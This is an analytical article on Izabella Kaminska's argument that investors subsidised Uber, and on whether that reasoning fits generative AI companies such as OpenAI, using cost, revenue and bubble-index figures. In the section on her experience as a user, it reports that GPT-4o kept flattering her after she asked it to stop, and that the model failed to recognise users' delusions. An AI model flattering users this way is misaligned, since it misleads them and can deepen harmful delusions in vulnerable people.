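# Izabella Kaminska on generative AI investment and a possible bubble

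## Kaminska's career and her argument about Uber

Izabella Kaminska is a financial journalist who writes about markets, money and technology companies. She edited FT Alphaville, the markets and finance blog of the *Financial Times*, from 2017 to January 2022, and now runs her own publication, The Blind Spot. In the 2010s she was among the first journalists to argue that Uber owed its growth to investors' money and had not found a cheaper way to run a taxi service. Since 2022 she has also written about generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request. Investors have put very large sums into it, and some commentators call the result a bubble, meaning that asset prices or investment run far above what later returns can justify.

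Uber and generative AI are linked by the investor subsidy, the use of investors' money to sell a product for less than it costs to provide. Uber's investors subsidised car rides. An AI company's costs of providing its product are mostly computing bills. Training cost is the computing cost of creating a model, and inference cost is the computing cost of running it for users. AI also needs heavy capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, whereas Uber was asset-light, meaning it owned little of the equipment its service depended on. AI companies often quote annualised revenue, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. The Uber figures below are for actual reporting periods.

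Kaminska started in 2001 as a junior reporter at the *Warsaw Business Journal*, and later worked in Azerbaijan, Georgia and Kabul and as a producer at CNBC before spending 13 years at the *Financial Times*. *The Blind Spot Plugs Into POLITICO* (Kaminska, 2023) gives these details and announces that she was joining the political news organisation POLITICO Europe as senior finance editor. She had founded The Blind Spot about a year earlier and kept publishing it alongside the new job. *Kaminska departs Politico to launch The Blind Spot* (Roush, 2026) reported on 27 January 2026 that she had left POLITICO to concentrate on her own publication, which was already almost four years old. She also writes The Peg, a daily newsletter about stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. Reletter's directory entry *The Peg* lists the newsletter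 under her name.

### The case against Uber

Kaminska's argument about Uber started from the fact that taxi companies keep very little of each fare. In *Uber and out*, a 2019 interview with the British online magazine spiked, she said it was strange that a business with such small margins could become a huge success while handing out vouchers. The transport consultant Hubert Horan, whose figures she had published in 2016, used data from traditional taxi operators in Chicago, San Francisco and Denver in the second part of *Can Uber Ever Deliver?*. Of every dollar that passengers paid, 58 cents went to the driver, 9 cents to fuel and direct fees, and 18 cents to the vehicle. That left 15 cents for dispatching, other overheads and profit, so the gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was about 15%.

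Those direct costs hardly fall as a taxi company grows, because each shift still needs one car and one driver. Horan concluded that Uber could not "grow into profitability" as Facebook or eBay had. Kaminska, however, told spiked that investors' belief in scale was true "to some degree", since low-margin businesses can work well when they are large.

Kaminska argued that Uber won customers mainly on price, with investors paying for the discount. She made the argument in "Mythbusting Uber's valuation", an FT Alphaville post that the investment blog Climateer Investing excerpted at length in *The FT's Izabella Kaminska Asks* (2016). Existing taxi firms had access to the same ride-hailing technology, she wrote, so technology could not explain Uber's low fares or its $62.5 billion valuation. She attributed both to cheap financing, which paid for promotional giveaways, lobbying and flooding cities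 with spare cars.

The spare cars matter because someone has to pay for them while they wait. A conventional taxi firm smooths its prices over the day and accepts that cabs will be scarce at busy times. Uber raised prices at busy times, which brought out more drivers and left many of them idle later on. Kaminska claimed that offering anyone a ride at any hour, at prices close to public transport, would require one spare driver for every potential rider at peak times. That overstates the number needed, since one driver can carry several passengers in an hour and potential riders do not all travel at once. But her point that drivers bore the cost of waiting does not depend on the ratio.

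Uber's investors could accept all this and still expect a profit because, as Kaminska described it, they planned for Uber to become the only large platform and then raise prices. She objected that the app had no protected technology and was easy to copy, so raising prices would invite new competitors. She also wrote, in "The taxi unicorn's new clothes" (December 2016, quoted by the urban planning website Planetizen), that "costs are costs, even if you're a monopoly". Passengers would take a bus or walk once the fare that covered Uber's costs exceeded what the convenience was worth to them.

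The technology analyst Ben Thompson disagreed that same month. In *Must-Read*, the economist DeLong (2016) set Thompson's piece beside Kaminska's posts. Thompson accepted that Uber had higher vehicle costs than taxi fleets and that some drivers were probably miscalculating their own expenses. But he thought it made sense to spend venture capital on building a large pool of drivers, because the pool gave Uber an advantage that grew with size (a supply-side network effect). He also thought the eventual market was much bigger than the taxi market, because Uber could replace private car ownership in some places.

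Another way for Uber to profit was to lose money on rides and earn it elsewhere. Kaminska told spiked that Facebook had made a similar move by turning to advertising, but that few companies can, and that there is "only so much advertising revenue in the world". She had already read Uber's expansion into food delivery in 2016 as a sign that rides alone were not profitable.

Self-driving cars were the most popular answer to the problem of driver costs, and the one she had the least patience with. Her reasoning goes back to a June 2016 post, "Why Uber's capital costs will creep ever higher", which survives in a long extract in Climateer Investing's *Uber and "Business Plans"* (2016). Uber kept its costs down by having drivers provide the cars and pay for insurance, fuel and maintenance. But the supply of people who own a suitable car and will work for low pay is limited. As it runs out, Uber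 must recruit drivers who rent their cars, and somebody has to finance those cars at a profit. Uber would come to resemble a car-leasing company, with the same kinds of debts and credit risks. A self-driving fleet would complete the change, because there would be no drivers left to supply cars. In 2019 she added that such a fleet loses value every year and needs maintenance, and that car rental companies, the nearest comparison, have tiny margins and depend on selling extras such as insurance.

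The *Financial Times* later estimated, in an article reposted by Climateer Investing (2020), that owning all of the about 4 million vehicles in Uber's network would make its $32 billion balance sheet roughly six times as large. That works out at an extra $160 billion, or $40,000 a car. Uber executives were considering trusts that would own the cars and pay outside investors a return of perhaps 6%. Such a trust would take the cars off Uber's books, but fares would still have to cover the investors' return, which would be $2,400 a year on a $40,000 car, before any depreciation.

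Asked directly whether Uber would ever make money, Kaminska answered that it was "a bit early to tell".

### Horan's figures and what they measure

The best-known number in the 2016 posts is that Uber's passengers were paying only 41% of the cost of their trips. Kaminska took it from Horan, and DeLong (2016) reproduced the passage in *Should-Read*. In the year to September 2015, Uber had revenue of $1.4 billion and lost $2 billion, so its costs were $3.4 billion, of which revenue covered 41%. For comparison, Horan (2016) noted in *Can Uber Ever Deliver?* that Amazon lost $1.4 billion on revenue of $2.8 billion in its worst four quarters.

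Horan worked from leaked accounts and had to estimate how some of the 2014 results divided between quarters, but this makes little difference. PhocusWire's *Uber's growth comes with staggering losses* gives revenue of $663 million and a loss of $987 million for the first half of 2015. Business Insider's *Leaked numbers show Uber generated more money in the third quarter* gives revenue of $498 million and a loss of $697 million for the third quarter. Over those nine months, revenue was again 41% of costs.

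The 41% is the share of Uber's own costs that its revenue covered, not the share of the whole cost of rides that passengers paid. Uber's revenue at that time was what remained after drivers had taken their share, which Horan himself put at 83% of what passengers paid. The 41% therefore leaves out most of the passengers' money and most of the cost of driving them. Any calculation of the passengers' share of the whole cost has to start from gross bookings, the total that passengers paid, which were $3.63 billion in the first half of 2015.

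| First half of 2015, $ billion | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's revenue as a share of Uber's own costs | 0.663 ÷ (0.663 + 0.987) | 40% |
| Passengers' payments as a share of the whole cost of trips | 3.63 ÷ (3.63 + 0.987) | 79% |
| Rise in fares needed to break even | 0.987 ÷ 3.63 | 27% |

So passengers were paying closer to four fifths of the cost than two fifths. Even that share is probably somewhat too high, because the cost includes what drivers received but not any wear on their cars that they failed to allow for. The last row unrealistically assumes that Uber keeps the whole increase and loses no customers, but it gives a rough idea of how much fares would have to rise. Horan wrote that there was no evidence passengers would pay more than twice as much, but on these numbers they did not need to.

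Horan's evidence on drivers is stronger. Between the first half of 2015 and the first half of 2016, Uber's loss before interest, tax and some other costs shrank from 108% of revenue to 62%, while drivers' share of passenger payments fell from 83% to 77%. Horan calculated that the loss would have been 122% of revenue if the drivers' share had stayed at 83%, so the whole improvement came out of drivers' pay. An early Uber driver in London, who shared cars, shifts and insurance with a group of colleagues, told Kaminska that their profit halved when Uber's cut went from 20% to 28%. That is plausible, because on £100 of fares the group would receive £72 instead of £80, which would halve its profit if it had been making £16.

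The magazine's introduction to the 2019 interview also gave a misleading figure for Uber's latest quarterly loss, $5.2 billion against revenue of $3.16 billion. In its results for that quarter, Uber (2019) attributed $3.9 billion of the loss to stock-based pay, most of which it had to record because it had just gone public. Another $298 million was a one-time award to drivers. Without these two items, the loss was $1.04 billion, about a fifth of the reported loss. That is still a third of revenue, and Abril (2019) calculated in *Uber's Stock Plunges 6% on Growing Losses* that it was 18% larger than the loss a year before.

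### What happened to Uber

In July 2022 Kaminska dropped the caution of the spiked interview. In *Can Uber Ever Deliver?*, Horan and Kaminska (2022) put the total losses of Uber's continuing car and delivery businesses at $31 billion by the end of 2021. They added that Uber had not produced a dollar of positive cash flow in 12 years. (The usual measure is free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure.) They wrote that Uber's business model was "incapable of generating sustainable profits".

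Uber then reported its first full-year operating profit, $1.1 billion for 2023 on revenue of $37.3 billion, followed by $2.8 billion on $44 billion for 2024. The 2022 article was wrong on its main point. The 2019 interview holds up better because Kaminska had said only that nobody could guarantee a profit.

Her claim about passengers was the least accurate. Fares rose, as she and Horan observed in 2022, and enough people kept paying them. The 41% figure may help explain the mistake. A company that has to more than double its prices will probably lose most of its customers, but one that needs to raise them by about a quarter, and can also take a larger cut from its drivers, has a much easier job.

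The claim that anyone could copy Uber was true of the app, but a new competitor would also need thousands of drivers and passengers in every city, and investors willing to pay for them. This is close to what Thompson had argued. Kaminska's own emphasis on cheap money supports the same conclusion, because once interest rates rose in 2022, it became harder to finance a price war like the one Uber had already fought.

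Critics reply that Uber made its profit by charging passengers more and paying drivers less, without becoming more efficient. There is some evidence for this. Drivers Union, a drivers' organisation, calculated in *Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025) that the average amount Uber kept from each trip rose from $4.69 in 2019 to $13.06 in 2024. Drivers Union is an interested party, and a larger sum per trip can come from higher fares as well as from lower pay. Uber, answering a different report, put its average share of US fares at around 20% after adjusting for insurance costs, so the two figures do not measure the same thing. If the critics are right, Kaminska was right that the low fares were temporary and paid for by investors, but her forecast was wrong. Investors had planned from the start to raise prices after winning the market, and she had doubted that this would work.

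Uber's profit is weak evidence for or against what she said about advertising, because the company-wide figure does not show how much came from adverts and how much from rides or food delivery. It also does not test what she said about self-driving fleets, because Uber became profitable while it was still asset-light, with human drivers who brought their own cars.

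## What Kaminska has written about AI since 2022

In The Blind Spot's *AI’s trillion-dollar Snow Crash problem*, a long newsletter dated 17 August 2025, Kaminska asked whether generative AI would make society any richer. She doubted that most of its uses in office work would. When she wrote about Uber, she had asked instead whether passengers would ever pay what their rides cost. She was more hopeful about AI in a podcast interview from about January 2025. The newsletter and interview are a small part of what she has published since 2022, so she may have said more about AI's finances elsewhere.

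### What would justify Nvidia's valuation

Kaminska's test was whether AI could add enough value to justify the stock market valuation of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI. She thought it could do so in only two ways. In the first, people would use AI exclusively to produce more or better goods, and her examples were smarter factories, cheaper houses and more effective antibiotics. In the second, AI would manipulate most of its users into settling for less and believing that they had chosen to. She compared this to soma, the drug that keeps people docile in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*.

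She ruled out everything else because she thinks most intellectual jobs add little through actual intelligence. In her view, they mainly determine who gets status and the scarce goods that come with it, and because the number of places is limited, one person's gain is another's loss.

Suppose 100 people apply for 10 jobs and all of them use AI to improve their applications. The employer still hires 10 people. Any one applicant may need AI to keep up, but as a group they have gained nothing and have paid for the software.

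Kaminska suggested that AI might therefore limit itself, and she linked this to the Grossman-Stiglitz paradox. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that market prices cannot reflect all available information, because if they did, nobody would profit from collecting it. Kaminska did not spell out the connection, but presumably she meant that AI stops giving buyers an advantage once everyone can buy it, so people have less reason to pay for it.

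This argument is flawed because Nvidia's valuation depends on the profits investors expect, and a company can make large profits from products that leave society no richer. The 100 applicants might all pay for AI because the others do. There is a limit to what they would pay, but it may be high. If each of the 10 jobs is worth $10,000 more to an applicant than the next best option, the applicants could spend up to $1,000 each before their combined spending exceeded the $100,000 at stake. The $1,000 would cover about four years of a subscription at $20 a month. Kaminska would have needed to estimate how much people will spend on this kind of competition before drawing a conclusion about Nvidia, but she gave no estimate.

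She also seems to underestimate how much office work produces something useful. A programmer who finishes software sooner has made something without anyone else having to lose. Of her own examples, using AI to contest a parking fine is close to zero-sum, since the council loses whatever the driver saves, but using it to summarise an analyst's note just saves time. AI could pay off without being confined to factories and medicine, as long as its productive uses were large enough.

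Earlier in the same newsletter, she called AI a great leveller because it helps working-class people find out where to get advice or who is responsible for a problem. Some of that help only moves money or status from one person to another. But someone who reaches the right office on the first attempt saves time for themselves and the staff. That saving is hard to fit into an account where AI creates value only in production or through manipulation.

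The Nvidia remark has some bearing on capital expenditure, because much of Nvidia's revenue comes from other companies buying chips for AI. If the chips do not lead to more output or more revenue, that spending was a mistake. But Kaminska did not work through the costs as she had for Uber's cars, or say how much AI companies would have to earn, or by when. Her forecast that AI would not have the impact most people expect is too vague to check.

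### Her experience as a user

AI companies have to persuade people to pay for their products. Kaminska's accounts of using AI give some idea of why she thought people would or would not find these products worth having, but they do not cover what the products cost to provide.

Kaminska was optimistic about AI in *Izabella Kaminska*, a MacroVoices interview from about January 2025. She described AI systems as logic machines that could compare huge numbers of facts and expose contradictions. She said this could help journalists uncover frauds, slush funds and other stories that no human reporter could find alone, provided people could trust the systems to be truthful. She thought independent journalists were already using AI more than the mainstream press. She did not discuss AI companies' revenue, spending or share prices.

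By August her expectations were more modest. She said she had originally been sceptical of AI because of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Newer versions of ChatGPT had changed her mind about some tasks. She used it to process her own unstructured material, to make her writing clearer and as a thesaurus, and thought it made her more productive. But she still did not trust it to look things up. That rules out much of what she had hoped for in January, although a reporter could still give an AI system a set of documents, ask it to find contradictions and check the answers.

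Her opinion then changed twice more. GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT that kept details from earlier conversations, impressed her for weeks because it seemed to know what she wanted to say. Then she noticed that it almost never told her she was wrong. She told it to stop flattering her and to argue, but it kept flattering her.

This reminded her of ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. ELIZA mostly turned what people typed into questions, yet Weizenbaum's secretary, who knew how it worked, asked for privacy while using it. Kaminska experimented with a more personal conversation with ChatGPT and felt herself being drawn in. She deleted the memory feature and went back to using AI only for routine work.

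Many other users wanted to keep what she had switched off. According to The Blind Spot, OpenAI withdrew its older models on 7 August 2025 and replaced them with GPT-5, which was less flattering and less personal. Users protested, and some grieved for GPT-4o. By 11 August OpenAI had confirmed that paying subscribers could keep the old model, and by 15 August it was making GPT-5 warmer.

Kaminska wondered whether OpenAI had made GPT-5 blander because of "AI psychosis", a popular term for delusions that people develop after long conversations with a chatbot. An *MIT Technology Review* article she quoted gives this some support. OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o failed to recognise when users were having delusions, and its internal tests indicated that GPT-5 blindly agreed with people much less often. But OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions about why it had retired the old model,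 so its motive is not known. The episode does show that enough customers cared about an agreeable chatbot for OpenAI to reverse its decision within days. This is awkward for a company that needs subscribers, if the same quality also harms some of them. Kaminska also asked whether OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had come to see the problem as a feature. She offered little evidence beyond the reversal and a picture of the Death Star that Altman had posted the day before the launch.

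She was also changing her own business because of AI. She planned to put more of The Blind Spot's effort into live events and reporting from personal experience, which she thought AI could not copy. This suggests she did not expect the technology to disappear.

### Hype, bubbles and Uber

The harshest remarks about AI in the August newsletter come from two of Kaminska's former colleagues, who told her over drinks around July 2025 that the hype was massively overinflated and that the whole thing would probably turn out to be a scam. They did not use AI and doubted that the public used it much. Kaminska argued with them. She thought dismissing AI had become a way for intellectuals to display their status, a habit she called "luxury intellectualism".

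Later in the newsletter she partly came round to her colleagues' view, writing that if AI does limit itself in the way she described, "my colleagues are most certainly right". But the position she endorsed was milder than theirs. She wrote that AI might make a difference in selected fields or under controlled use, but that in most other circumstances people should not rely on it to think for them. That falls well short of calling AI a scam. It also doesn't settle whether AI is a bubble, because investors can pay far too much for a useful product.

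Kaminska also questioned the judgement of people in the AI business. The newsletter's title refers to *Snow Crash*, Neal Stephenson's 1992 novel about a virus that crashes people's minds and to which hackers are especially vulnerable. She reported fears that chatbots were having a similar effect on whole teams at AI companies, and mentioned an AI investor whose posts on the social network X had become paranoid. She also described technology executives, some of whom she knew, who told people to run a white paper through AI if they could not understand it. She called it "a major system failure" for someone to raise millions on an idea they could not explain in person.

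That is a fair complaint about how investors choose what to fund, but it rests on anecdotes, which don't show how much money has gone to people like this. A founder who explains things badly may still have a product that sells.

Kaminska also gave the example of Travis Kalanick, Uber's former chief executive, who had said on a podcast that the chatbot Grok had helped him get close to breakthroughs in quantum physics. She thought this unlikely, and used him to illustrate delusions of grandeur, not to comment on Uber's finances. She did not call AI a bubble, compare AI companies with Uber or claim that investors were subsidising people's use of chatbots, either in her discussion of Nvidia or in the January interview.

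Kaminska also said in that interview that markets may not react to an uncomfortable fact, even a public one, until enough people accept it. An investor who knows the fact early still cannot tell when prices will react. Her examples were political scandals and the origins of COVID-19, and she did not extend the point to AI companies. If it does apply to them, they could report heavy losses for years before their valuations fell.

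The Blind Spot's headlines from late 2025 are mostly about stablecoins. A November essay, "Prepare for the return of certainty and capital intensity", doesn't mention AI in its title or opening, which describes people overwhelmed by information and by influencers competing for their attention. "Capital intensity" could describe AI data centres, which need a lot of equipment for what they produce, but the title and opening are no basis for attributing a view on AI spending to Kaminska.

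## Testing the argument on AI companies

This section applies Kaminska's argument about Uber to AI companies to test her reasoning, and does not report her views on them. She claimed that investors were paying much of the cost of Uber's rides, that rivals could easily copy the app, that few companies can rescue themselves with advertising, and that somebody has to finance the equipment. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the easiest AI company to check these claims against because journalists have found out more about its finances than about its rivals'.

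### Who pays for ChatGPT

In 2024 OpenAI had revenue of about $4 billion and costs of about $9 billion. Hubert Horan, who supplied Kaminska's Uber figures, writes in his 2026 American Affairs essay *Understanding the LLM Bubble* that OpenAI spent $2.25 for every dollar of revenue. Revenue therefore covered 44% of its costs, close to Uber's 41%.

The ratio is misleading because about $3 billion of the spending was for training. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) list OpenAI's other costs that year: $2.4 billion for inference and hosting, $700 million for salaries, $600 million for administration, and $300 million for sales and marketing. These total $4 billion, the same as revenue. Leaving aside pay in shares and a payment to Microsoft, OpenAI roughly broke even on its existing products and lost money because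 it was developing new ones.

Training cost does not rise with the number of customers, unlike the cost of providing taxi rides. If OpenAI doubles its customers, the training cost per customer halves.

OpenAI's clearest investor subsidy goes to its free users. In 2025, according to reports that Sevilla and colleagues cite, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on computing for paying customers and about $4 billion on computing for free users. Its revenue was $13.1 billion, so paying customers as a group brought in nearly three times the computing cost of serving them. Some still lost it money, and Sam Altman said in early 2025 that OpenAI's $200-a-month subscription was unprofitable because people used it more than expected. OpenAI could reduce much of the subsidy by limiting free use, without raising prices for existing paying customers, but free use is also its main way of attracting subscribers.

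### Whether a model earns back its development cost

Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, have argued that each model brings in enough revenue to cover the cost of developing it. On this view, AI companies lose money only because they are already building the next, more expensive model.

Sevilla and colleagues tested this on GPT-5 and revised their estimates in March 2026. They had no accounts for individual models, so they counted everything OpenAI sold between GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 and the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December. OpenAI's monthly revenue had passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year, which implied revenue of about $6 billion for the period. They estimated inference cost at $4 billion by assuming that it rose and fell with revenue during the year. That left a gross profit of $2 billion and a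 gross margin of about 30%, with a likely range of 25% to 45%. Spending on staff, marketing and administration used up nearly all of this profit.

OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025, but there is no clear way to decide how much of that to attribute to GPT-5. Sevilla and colleagues counted only the four months before the release, when OpenAI spent about $5 billion. This choice favored OpenAI, since some of the work probably began earlier. Even so, the gross profit covered only 40% of the $5 billion.

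GPT-5 might have earned the rest with more time as OpenAI's leading model, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. This is a serious problem for Altman and Amodei's argument, because if a company must keep building new models to keep its customers, development is a regular cost of staying in business. But some of the research behind GPT-5 will also have helped its successors, so charging all of it to GPT-5 makes that model look worse than it was.

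Growth could solve the problem if development costs stopped rising. At a 30% gross margin, OpenAI would need about $17 billion of revenue in four months to cover $5 billion of research and development. That is an annual rate of $50 billion, which matches OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of November 2026, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

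But OpenAI's spending has risen too. Landymore gives its operating loss for the latest quarter as $13.5 billion. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at about $17 billion, or 1.7 times OpenAI's. OpenAI's revenue was therefore about $10 billion, and its costs were about $23.5 billion.

| | Revenue, $ billion | Costs, $ billion | Revenue as a share of costs |
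|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, year to September 2015 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 41% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 4 | 9 | 44% |
| OpenAI, 2024, running costs only | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | 10 | 23.5 | 43% |

OpenAI's quarterly revenue in 2026 was about ten times its 2024 average, but it covered almost the same proportion of costs. The comparison is rough because the 2024 costs exclude stock-based pay and the 2026 costs may include it. Still, these figures show little sign that growth is bringing OpenAI closer to a profit.

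OpenAI's annualised revenue also stayed flat between the end of September and the end of November, and was about 20% below what the company had hoped for. Landymore attributes this largely to the poor reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2. Part of the $50 billion is a forecast, since OpenAI adds its subscription income to a projection of how much customers will use its other products over a year.

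Anthropic looks much less like Uber. Its operating losses over its entire history total less than OpenAI lost in that one quarter, according to Landymore, and it now has higher revenue. An AI company can evidently reach this size without losses as large as OpenAI's.

### Copying and prices

A company that copied Uber's app still needed drivers and passengers in every city, which helped protect Uber from competitors. AI companies lack this protection because a business that buys access to a model can often send the same work to a different one, and a rival can serve customers anywhere from a few data centres.

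Some of the rivals are open-weight models, which their developers publish so that anyone with suitable computers can run them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released one called R1, which was comparable to OpenAI's o1 on many tasks and much cheaper. A company that runs someone else's open-weight model pays for inference but not for training.

In 2025, OpenAI spent about 34 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing for paying customers. A competitor with the same computing costs and no free users could charge a little over a third of OpenAI's prices and still cover those costs. If OpenAI matched those prices, it would have nothing left for free users, staff or new models.

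A cheaper model is only a threat where it is good enough. Anthropic's revenue suggests that many businesses will pay more for a model they prefer, although it does not show how much more they would have paid without the competition. Sevilla and colleagues also suggest that leading companies could protect their profits by specialising, as Anthropic has in programming, or by building models that keep learning from each customer and so become harder to leave. The users who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o were already reluctant to switch, even to another OpenAI model. Prices may also stay high at the top if only a few companies can afford to compete there.

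But a company that charges more for having the best model has to keep producing the best model. Copying therefore makes it harder for the company to stop paying for development, even if open-weight models never catch up completely.

### Advertising

OpenAI has turned to advertising, which Kaminska said few companies could do successfully. Huxiu reports that its annualised advertising revenue has risen from $2 billion to $3 billion, about 6% of its total revenue. In January, Sevilla and colleagues estimated that adverts could bring in $2 billion to $15 billion a year without any growth in users, so OpenAI has already passed the bottom of that range.

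Advertising at this level cannot cover OpenAI's cash shortfall. Huxiu says that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, fifteen times its annualised advertising revenue of $3 billion. A fairer comparison is with the cost of serving free users, since they are the obvious audience for adverts. Computing for free users cost about $4 billion in 2025, so $3 billion would have paid for three quarters of it. That cost has probably grown since then, but adverts could bring the free service closer to paying for itself.

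If advertising revenue is as limited as Kaminska thought, OpenAI will have to take some of it from Google and Meta, which have far more experience selling adverts. For now, $3 billion is too little to judge whether it can.

### Financing the computers

Uber relies on its drivers to supply cars, and OpenAI similarly pays companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle to supply computing capacity in data centres. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), described this policy in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* as "keeping the balance sheet light, partnering rather than owning".

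OpenAI's arrangement is riskier than Uber's in one respect, because OpenAI has made commitments that run for years, whereas Uber did not have to pay drivers while they waited for passengers. Friar says the contracts are flexible and OpenAI commits money in stages as demand appears, so it may be able to postpone some of the spending.

*OpenAI won't make money by 2030* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported a November 2025 estimate by the bank HSBC of how much more money OpenAI would need. HSBC expected OpenAI to spend $792 billion on cloud computing and AI infrastructure between late 2025 and 2030, and to have revenue of $213 billion a year by 2030. That would leave a shortfall of $207 billion, which OpenAI would have to fill by borrowing, selling shares or earning more than HSBC expected.

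HSBC calculated that OpenAI could add $194 billion of revenue if 20% of its users paid instead of 10%. This seems enough to close most of the gap, but paying users are likely to use more computing, which would use up some of the extra revenue. HSBC thought OpenAI would need new capital after 2030 even on optimistic assumptions.

OpenAI's more recent projections show it still depends heavily on investors. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, 80% more than it forecast at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027. Huxiu also reports that OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and had raised only about $11 billion by 6 November. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts its computing commitments at $750 billion through 2030. Spread evenly over the four years from 2027, that is about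 $188 billion a year, nearly four times its current annualised revenue.

OpenAI answers that computing capacity brings in revenue. Friar measures capacity by the electrical power the computers can draw. It grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to more than $20 billion. In all three years, OpenAI had about $10 billion of annualised revenue for each gigawatt. If that ratio held, the 36 gigawatts it was aiming for by the end of the decade would bring in about $360 billion a year, far more than HSBC forecast.

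This pattern could mean that more capacity let OpenAI serve more customers, or that OpenAI bought capacity because it expected more customers. The events of autumn 2026 count against the simplest version of Friar's argument, because insiders blamed the stalled revenue on a disappointing model, not a shortage of computers.

The same figures can also be read less favorably. Horan objected that Uber's direct costs hardly fell as it grew. OpenAI has a similar problem if each additional $10 billion of revenue needs another gigawatt, although some of that capacity goes to research and the cost of a gigawatt's worth of useful work may fall.

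AI chips, like self-driving cars, lose value every year. In his *American Affairs* essay, Horan claims that cloud companies spread the cost of chips over five or six years when the chips are useful for only three, and that this overstates their earnings by $26 billion. For example, chips that cost $30 billion reduce profits by $5 billion a year if the owner spreads the cost over six years, and by $10 billion a year over three. Horan may be too pessimistic about older chips, since they can still do less demanding work. But if he is right, the companies that rent computers to OpenAI will eventually have to charge more or accept lower profits.

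### Horan's comparison with Uber's flotation

Horan directly compares AI companies with Uber, basing the comparison on their investors' aims rather than their similar costs. He says that investors in both cases wanted an enormous payday from a flotation, the first sale of a company's shares to the public, without having built a viable business. In his account, Uber's investors achieved this by promoting a story in which heroic innovators were fighting a corrupt taxi cartel. AI companies have promoted a similar story about superintelligence, which they say will cure diseases and transform the economy.

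He describes three bubbles that reinforce each other: overinvestment by AI companies, excessive share prices, and politicians' reliance on AI for economic growth. He thinks the combination makes this bubble more dangerous than earlier ones. Railways and telecoms networks also remained partly useful after investors lost money on them, whereas AI chips soon become obsolete.

Horan may be right about what investors want, but their motives do not show what a company is worth. People who invest early in a good company also want to sell their shares at a high price. His case therefore depends on his claim that customers will never pay enough, which has held up poorly. He wrote that users saw no major benefit from two years of upgrades to ChatGPT, and that AI could automate only relatively low-value work. He also treated OpenAI's revenue as roughly what all users of such products would pay. By the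 third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI, and together they took in about $27 billion that quarter. That is still short of the hundreds of billions a year that Horan said the industry would need, but it is far above the $4 billion he gave for all of 2024.

Sevilla and colleagues use Uber to make the opposite point. They note that Uber accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion before its first profitable year in 2023, and cite it as a company whose investors were right to be patient. Uber can support either side because it did become profitable, but only after heavy losses and changes to how it operated. OpenAI has less time to do the same, because at the rate of its latest quarterly loss it would lose as much as Uber's whole deficit in a little over seven months.

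### What a warning from the press is worth

Economists at London Business School and the University of Cambridge have tried to measure whether financial journalists can recognise a bubble. In *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*, Grotteria and Othen (2026) reported the main result as a 97% probability that AI was in a financial bubble.

The researchers used large language models to analyse about 796,000 articles that *The Economist* published between 1843 and 2013. Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, reports that about 468,000 of them discussed financial markets substantively. The models scored these articles for signs of speculation, and the researchers combined the scores into an index. They compared the index with 22 known bubbles in ten countries and then extended it to September 2026.

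The 97% probability of an AI bubble comes from only one of three statistical models. The other two give about 40%, according to *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The model that gives 97% for AI gave 92% at the peak of the dot-com bubble in 2000. All three results are high by historical standards, but they differ so much that it is unwise to rely on the 97%.

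The index is also far from perfect at recognising past bubbles. Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026) reports that the index was higher during a bubble than in a normal month in 74% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. For the dot-com bubble the figure was 94%. The researchers caution that recognising a bubble is different from predicting when it will burst, so the London Business School headline about a "major market collapse" overstates the evidence.

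Their most useful finding for judging Kaminska, or any other journalist, is that the press overstates the risk of a crash. On average, the articles implied a 20% chance of a major crash within six months, but crashes followed only 5.7% of the time, a rate of roughly one every nine years. A journalist who predicted a crash every six months would never miss one, but about 94% of the predictions would be wrong.

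A warning is therefore more informative when it is unusual for the person giving it. The researchers also found that, for the press as a whole, what mattered was whether journalists sounded more worried than usual. By this standard, a writer who is sceptical of most technology companies adds little by criticising another, unless the new criticism is much stronger or comes with new evidence. A change of mind is more informative. CFi.CN's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026) mentions that Owen Lamont, a well-known scholar who had not believed there was an AI bubble, recently raised to 70% his estimate of the chance that US shares were in one.

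A journalist's reasoning about a particular company can still be useful, even if the journalist has often been wrong about crashes. Readers can check a claim about OpenAI's costs against its accounts.

### The markets in autumn 2026

Share prices fell sharply soon after the month covered by the economists' estimate. CFi.CN reported on 27 November that Nvidia, whose valuation Kaminska had questioned, was about 48% below its peak. On 4 December, news of OpenAI's disappointing revenue set off another fall in Asian technology shares, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI misses internal revenue targets at $50bn annualised* (2026).

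Yet investors still put very large sums into AI. Landymore reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the biggest flotation ever, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

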